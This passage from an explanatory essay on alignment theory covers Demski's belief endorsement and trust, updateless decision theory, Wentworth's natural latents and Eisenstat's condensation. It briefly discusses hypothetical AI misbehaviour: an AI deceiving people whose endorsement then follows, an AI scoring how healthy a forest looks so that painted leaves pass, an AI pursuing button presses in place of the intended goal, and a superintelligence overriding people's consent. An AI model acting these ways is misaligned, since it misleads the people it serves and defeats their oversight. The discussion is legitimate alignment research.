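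Total trust therefore seems better for deciding whether to hand decisions to an AI, which may be very well informed without being perfectly calibrated. Endorsement is more useful for working out what a particular internal state means, because it assigns the state an exact value.

### Agents weaker than the observer

One objection to the test is that a strong chess player won't copy a beginner's moves, and adults do most things better than children, but beginners and children are clearly agents. Demski replied that children often surprise adults in pursuing their own goals. He also suggested judging from a more limited perspective, with less information or less time to think. A grandmaster with a tenth of a second per move might well copy a beginner who had thought for ten minutes. A reader pointed out that the level of description matters too, since an adult who had to set a child's joint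 angles or time each muscle's contraction would do much worse than the child.

These replies handle the examples, but they give up some of the advantage over Yudkowsky's measure, which was that Alice was supposed to use her honest beliefs. If she has to pretend to know less than she does, someone must decide how much less, and an observer who knows little enough will count almost anything as an agent.

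Alice has to pretend in a similar way to recognize false beliefs. If she knows that the blindfolded person is in Paris, she won't adopt their belief that a London street is around the corner. To see it as a belief, she has to judge it as she would have before she learned where the person was. Demski suggests, for other reasons, that Alice should judge from her prior, the probabilities she had before seeing any evidence.

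### Legitimacy

So far Alice has judged Bob by his own goal, but in what Demski calls absolute endorsement, she judges him by hers. He speculates that this may be related to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because an agent that absolutely endorsed someone's actions should be content to let them rewrite its code.

People don't want every kind of influence on their thinking, though, even if they would go along with it. Demski calls the good kind "legitimate", and compares the relationship between legitimacy and endorsement to the one between goodness and utility. Utility can represent any agent's preferences, however horrible, while goodness is what people care about. Similarly, any agent can endorse things, but legitimate reasoning reliably tends toward the truth. Correct proofs and well-conducted science are legitimate, unlike wireheading or taking a pill that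 makes you want to murder people.

Endorsement and legitimacy don't always coincide. A child may hate math homework and do it only under pressure, then grow up to love mathematics and be grateful for the pressure. Perhaps the pressure was legitimate even though the child would never have agreed to it. But later gratitude doesn't show that the pressure was legitimate, because someone who took the murder pill might be grateful too.

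Demski thinks that people might, in some sense nobody has yet spelled out, prefer to align an AI with legitimacy rather than endorsement, but that they can only aim at particular forms of endorsement and hope to get close enough. An AI aligned with endorsement can, roughly, do only what people would consent to. He calls it bad behavior to deliberately build a superintelligent AI that overrides people's endorsement in the name of legitimacy, because its builders would be imposing their own guess about legitimate values on everyone else.

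The warning is sensible, since people who override others' consent often feel sure that they are right. Following endorsement means that some good changes will never happen. It also doesn't protect people whom an AI has already misled, since they may endorse whatever it does next.

### Deferring to an AI's model

One commenter on Wentworth's original essay about the pointers problem proposed that a solution should be a theory of deferral, covering when a person defers to the AI's model and how they translate its variables into their own. Belief endorsement provides both, with the condition for deferring in its equation and the translation in its quotation marks.

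Suppose an AI uses soil chemistry to give each forest a health score between 0 and 1. Someone who cares about a forest can trust its score without understanding the chemistry, as long as they believe that about 90% of the forests scoring 0.9 are healthy in their own sense of the word. They can then accept the AI's warning about a soil disease they have never heard of, as patients accept a diagnosis. But if they suspect that the AI is scoring how healthy the forest looks, they will discount a score of 0.9, since painted leaves could produce it.

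But if they don't suspect this, they will endorse the score anyway. Endorsement depends on what the person believes about the AI, so successful deception can produce it as easily as a good track record can. Endorsement also doesn't settle whether the engineered plantation is healthy. If the person's concept of health doesn't determine an answer there, the score can't be right about it 90% of the time.

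Another comment in the thread argued that nobody should impose a translation from outside, because how to handle a mismatch between models depends on what the person wants. Wentworth agreed with the comment that a fully satisfactory solution needs a philosophical account of what to do when translation fails, but he rejected its suggestion that there is probably no general method for matching models. A match can fail outright, as when people value ghosts, and he wants the method to report an error then instead of returning a wrong answer. He expects few such errors in practice if his theory of natural abstractions is right.

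The two positions are largely compatible. A method like Wentworth's could generate candidate translations, and endorsement could test whether the person has reason to accept them. Endorsement can't generate the translations itself, because its definition takes the translation as given.

The same limit applies when an agent changes its own world-model. Demski doesn't work through this case in *Meaning & Agency*, but the agent's old self can take Alice's place and its new self Bob's. In de Blanc's corridor, both models have a right end, so the old self can accept the new self's opinion about whether the agent is there. If the goal is instead the third of the old model's four cells, the old self would first need to know which of the new model's five cells counts as the third, and endorsement doesn't provide that.

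Concepts with no counterpart in the old model are harder still. Demski holds that a conditional probability can make sense even when the condition has probability zero. For example, one can ask how likely a meteor is to hit land if it lands exactly on the equator. But the equator is part of the model, whereas a four-cell model has no event for the five-cell corridor, not even one with probability zero.

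Endorsing choices instead of beliefs avoids some of this problem. A doctor from 1850 has no concept of a virus, so they can't endorse a modern doctor's beliefs about one. They could still endorse the modern doctor's treatments by looking at whether patients recover, because both doctors understand recovery. This works only as long as the old goal still applies. The people in Demski's ghost example might accept a trusted adviser's belief that there are no ghosts, but they wouldn't learn from it what to care about instead.

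### Trust as not wanting to change something

Demski has more recently studied when trust is justified. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. People who justifiably trust an AI have no reason to wish it had been built differently. An AI that trusts people doesn't interfere when they want to change it or switch it off.

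The paper's theorems cover only the simplest case, an agent that trusts itself. They concern updateless decision theory, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation you are in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10, but before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself to do so.

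If such an agent chooses its actions for all possible situations in one computation, and its reward depends only on how it behaves, it is easy to prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because there is only one decision and so nothing for the agent to trust. A harder theorem covers an agent that decides one action at a time and knows only the rule behind its other decisions. It doesn't know what those decisions will be, just as Yudkowsky doesn't know the turns in advance when he is in his friend's car. But the proof needs strong assumptions. Each modification can fix only one other action, and the agent must estimate the value of its best action as well as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

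In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a second paper as an incremental improvement because it gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, instead of treating self-modifications as a special class of actions whose effects are certain. According to MATS, he also plans to model human intellectual progress and AI progress as two logical inductors, idealized reasoners whose beliefs improve the longer they compute, and to ask when one should trust the other. The essay *We are confused about agency* is less optimistic about the general project. Its author doubts that there is an elegant unified theory of agents with limited computing power, though he agrees that trust between people and AI systems is among the things researchers still need to understand.

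*Coherent Care* (2026), which Demski wrote in preparation for his next theorem, returns to changes of world-model. He describes an agent as many decisions that share a purpose, so good advice for one decision shouldn't make it work against the others. He wants to let those decisions use different sets of concepts, because this seems important for trust between humans and AIs. But updateless decision theory needs a prior for judging them all, which is a strong assumption when a human and an AI don't divide the world into the same possibilities. He mentions the option of giving each decision its own prior along with its current beliefs.

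## Natural latents, condensation and whether different minds share concepts

Endorsement can test a translation between two agents' concepts but can't produce one. Wentworth expects good translations to exist in most cases, because he thinks the world leads different minds to the same concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. If he is right, an AI that nobody taught about trees would still develop something like the concept of a tree, and people could look for that concept inside it.

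Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin *Natural Latents* with a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. But they point out that concepts often match in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings almost completely before they heard it. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and researchers have had some success in merging separate networks. These examples are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of mind, because babies share a brain design with their parents and language models learn from human writing. Both might end up with human concepts even if the world allowed for others.

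### Natural latents

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies two conditions. First, the parts of the data are independent given the latent's value, so it explains everything they have in common. Second, any single part is enough to recover the latent's value.

Temperature is an example. In a sealed container of gas that has settled down, you can work out the temperature of the whole from any sizable chunk. Once you know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk give you almost no information about those in a distant chunk. The bias of a die also qualifies, at least approximately, if the two parts are the first 500 rolls and the next 500. It wouldn't if every roll were a separate part, because you can't work out the bias from a single roll.

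In Demski's model, the five symptoms are independent given depression. But someone who sleeps badly may not be depressed, so one symptom isn't enough to infer depression. In an earlier version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell required only that you could leave out any one part without losing information about the latent. Depression comes closer to meeting that requirement, since four symptoms may reveal it almost as well as five.

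The agreement theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who divide some data into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. Each agent has latent variables that fully explain the connection between the parts. If Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows the values of Bob's latents can calculate the value of hers, whatever latents he uses. If his latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

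This holds because Alice's latent can be recovered from each part of the data, so the parts have that information in common. Bob's latents account for everything the parts have in common, so they must include it. Only latents that can be recovered from each part have this guarantee. Bob might use either whole part as his latent, since that trivially explains its connection with the other part. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if it can be recovered from the part he chose.

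The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error with entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits the best possible code needs to record a variable's value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. If she had to guess that result from a second batch of 1,000 flips, her remaining uncertainty would average 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias can tell which side came up more often in Carol's batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

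The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but an AI that looks after forests is useful because it predicts forests better than people do. Alice and Bob only have to agree about the two parts, though, so the theorem can still apply where people already predict well.

It also doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Bob may know the position and speed of every molecule in half the gas, which determines the temperature, without ever having thought about temperature. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for the stronger claim that minds converge. A natural latent contains the least information that explains how the parts are connected, so systems with limited capacity to pass information along should often end up using it. Systems that have to cope with unreliable inputs should often track it too, because every part reveals it. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

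Errors measured in entropy are also averages, which can hide rare cases. Suppose two concepts of a healthy forest agree about everything except engineered plantations, which both agents give a probability of one in a million. Each concept then determines the other to within about 0.00002 bits, well inside any practical error bound. But an AI pursuing the concept that counts plantations as healthy might plant them everywhere.

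### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar goals, but it deals with many concepts at once. In his review, *Condensation* (2025), Demski contrasts it with compression. A compressed file is as short as possible, but you usually have to decompress all of it to look anything up. Eisenstat instead counts only how much of a record you have to read to answer your questions.

Demski imagines an information desk where the clerks rely entirely on notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks tagged with a question must together be enough to answer it, and the only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk fetches. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, for example, so it makes sense to give those their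 own notebook, tagged with both subjects. Otherwise the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a guest who asked about both.

In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are latent variables, and their entropy takes the place of their length. Suppose S records whether the trains are on strike, while N1 and N2 record whether the elevators at stations 1 and 2 are working. The three variables are independent, and each has an entropy of one bit because it is as likely to be true as false. A guest who asks question X1 wants to know about the strike and the elevator at station 1, so the answer is the pair (S, N1). The answer to X2 is (S, N2).

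| Notebooks | Cost of X1 | Cost of X2 | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate notebooks for S, N1 and N2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| One notebook with everything | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One full notebook for each question | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |

Under any arrangement, a guest must read at least as many bits as the entropy of the answers, which is 2 bits for either question and 3 for both. Separate notebooks for S, N1 and N2 always achieve this minimum. With one big notebook, a guest who asks about one station also reads about the other station's elevator, and with two full notebooks, a guest who asks both questions reads about the strike twice. S is also a natural latent here, because either answer reveals it and the answers have nothing else in common.

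The simplest way to score a set of notebooks is to add up their entropies. Eisenstat's conditioned score instead counts only what each notebook adds to the notebooks that have all of its tags and at least one more, because the clerk always fetches those with it. For example, a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics also fetches the one on differential equations, so the first doesn't need to repeat anything in the second. If the N1 notebook contained all of X1, it would still count as one bit, because the clerk would also have S. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, its conditioned score equals the entropy of the answers.

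Eisenstat's comparison theorem shows that any two perfect condensations of the same questions must correspond to each other. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, explains that this agreement is cumulative. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions together contain the same information in both condensations. For instance, one clerk may have notebooks for S and N1, while another has notebooks for S and X1. N1 and X1 are different variables, but each pair of notebooks determines the other. An approximate version of the theorem covers condensations that are only close to perfect.

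Perfect condensations don't always exist, however. Suppose Ann and Ben each vote yes or no by flipping a fair coin, and guests may ask how Ann voted, how Ben voted, or whether the votes differed. Any two answers determine the third. Each answer has one bit of entropy, but all three together have only two bits.

A perfect set of notebooks would therefore contain two bits in total. A notebook with only one tag would have to be empty, because a guest who has asked two of the questions shouldn't need any more text for the third. So all the text would be in notebooks with at least two tags. If three guests each asked a different question, the clerk would fetch every bit at least twice, for a total of at least four. But with a perfect condensation, the clerk would fetch only one bit per guest, or three in total. In *Condensation*, Demski traces the general problem to interaction information, a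 measure of what three or more variables have in common, which can be negative. Here, a perfect condensation would need a shared notebook with a length of minus one bit.

The clerks could still keep one notebook for Ann's vote and another for Ben's, and fetch both when someone asks whether the votes differed. This uses one bit more than necessary for that question, and is otherwise optimal. They could instead keep notebooks for Ann's vote and for whether the votes differed, and work out Ben's vote from those. The two schemes have different sets of basic concepts but get the same score.

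### Are the concepts objective?

The theories of natural latents and condensation are closely connected. Anyone who has a natural latent can build a condensation by putting the latent in a notebook with every tag and each answer in its own notebook. If the latent is only approximately natural, the errors in its two conditions add up.

In the other direction, a condensation gives a weak natural latent for any group of questions. This latent is the bundle of notebooks that at least two of the questions share. Given the bundle, the answers are independent, and you can recover the bundle from all the answers but one. The latent is only weak because, if just two of the questions share a notebook, the answers to the others may not reveal what is in it. If nearly everything the questions share is common to all of them, the bundle is an ordinary natural latent.

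The agreement theorem for natural latents is then a special case of the comparison theorem. If two people each build a condensation around their own natural latent, both condensations are perfect, so the notebooks with every tag must contain the same information. Condensation is more general because it also covers concepts that only some of the questions share and details that matter to one question, such as the state of one elevator. Demski believes Wentworth's theory leaves out such details.

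Eisenstat nevertheless sees his goals as somewhat different. According to *Condensation*, he finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is a universally correct way to represent things. He wants to allow for what agents have in common without assuming that such a way exists. Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since under the right conditions it also picks out a correct set of latent variables, apart from differences in how people write them down.

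Both of them have a point, because the correct latents depend on the questions. If nobody asked about station 2, there would be no reason to separate the strike from the elevator at station 1. Demski thinks of the questions as whatever interests the people asking, and Eisenstat avoids calling them observations because dividing observations into variables already takes concepts. Natural latents also depend on how people divide the data into parts. Both theories therefore show that agents who already agree about something must agree about more, which is closer to Eisenstat's view. Wentworth could reply that the world makes some divisions much more useful than others, as distance does for the gas, but neither theorem establishes that.

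Eisenstat is also interested in weaker kinds of agreement. Suppose one person summarizes a randomly wandering price by its value every Monday, and another by its value every Thursday. The two sets of variables don't match one to one, but the nearest Thursday prices give a fair estimate of each Monday price. He would like a theorem for cases like this, where a few of one person's variables approximately determine each of the other's.

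### Condensing a neural network

Demski suggests two ways to use condensation in interpretability. Researchers could treat a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it runs) as the questions and condense them into features that are easier to understand. They could also build new models that condense information, in the hope that their structure would be easier to interpret. One reader added that some AI memory systems already store documents with tags or summaries, much like the notebooks.

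Kirchner has used Eisenstat's score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. These included a sparse autoencoder, which learns to describe activations using only a few features at a time, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. On artificial data with seven known shared features, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the correct answer. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories.

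But the autoencoder did worse than principal component analysis on lists of random words that ended by repeating the first word. The shared information in these lists was which of 50 words was repeated. The autoencoder's best features each picked out a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", while principal component analysis found features that each covered about a fifth of the words.

The score therefore seems to measure something useful about features. But Kirchner points out that these experiments didn't test the comparison theorem, which would require checking whether two sets of features with good scores contain the same concepts. The results also depended on treating positions in the text as the questions. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately, which may only mean that positions were the wrong questions.

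Demski has doubts about condensation, partly because it ignores the computation needed to work out an answer from the notebooks. He also finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial, and hard to justify except by the results they make possible. If an index told the clerks exactly what to fetch for each combination of questions, the system with the least to fetch would have a separate compressed notebook for every combination, with no shared concepts. Demski suggests counting storage as well as fetching. Compressing everything together would minimize storage, while compressing each answer separately would minimize fetching, and useful abstractions might appear somewhere in between.

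In January 2026, Demski called the property he is looking for local relevance, meaning that people can answer typical questions from a small part of the record. You can tell that a number is negative from its minus sign alone, but you need to look at a whole photograph to see what it is a picture of. Compression can destroy this property. Suppose half of all days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy and a quarter are rainy. The codes 0, 10 and 11 give the shortest possible record on average, and each day keeps its own code. But if all three are equally likely, the shortest record has to encode several days together, because no whole number of binary digits corresponds to a probability of one third.

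Demski therefore considers symbols that can count as a fractional number of bits, so that each day could have its own symbol of about 1.6 bits. This would also help the version of condensation that uses written notebooks. There, a single flip of even a very biased coin takes a full digit to record, so the clerks gain nothing from a notebook about the bias. He isn't sure how best to develop the idea.

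One skeptical reader of the review argued that having one notebook for each question always counts as perfect, which would make the theory useless. This is wrong when guests can ask both questions at once, because the full notebooks in the strike example then take 4 bits instead of 3. Demski replied to a similar doubt that the best condensation typically recovers the variables people would want anyway, and he recommended working through examples.

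Another reader worried that different AIs might organize information differently, that humans might be unable to prove anything useful about how they do it, and that interpretable AIs might not be competitive. Demski replied that Eisenstat had proved that minds organize information similarly under some conditions, and that the theory gives researchers a framework for proving more. He also saw some hope in the way condensation makes information interpretable by making it useful. The reader asked how strong this evidence was, and suspected that such theories are too general to prove much without questionable assumptions. The criticism is fair for existing networks, because nobody has shown that their activations come close to a perfect condensation.

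*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain networks completely toward work likely to improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations.

### From a shared concept to a goal

Even if researchers found a concept of a healthy forest that a person and an AI share, the AI's goal might not refer to it, just as the AI in Wentworth's fusion example understood the request but pursued button presses. Someone would have to make the AI's plans depend on the shared concept, and neither theorem describes how to do that.

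People would also have to know which concept they had found. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. For example, a person and an AI might share both "dog" and "dog or fox", but sharing them wouldn't determine which one a given feature means.

Some of the things people value may not be natural latents. In Demski's ghost example, an AI with an excellent model of the world would have a concept of people's beliefs about their ancestors' ghosts, but it would not need the ghosts themselves to explain its data.
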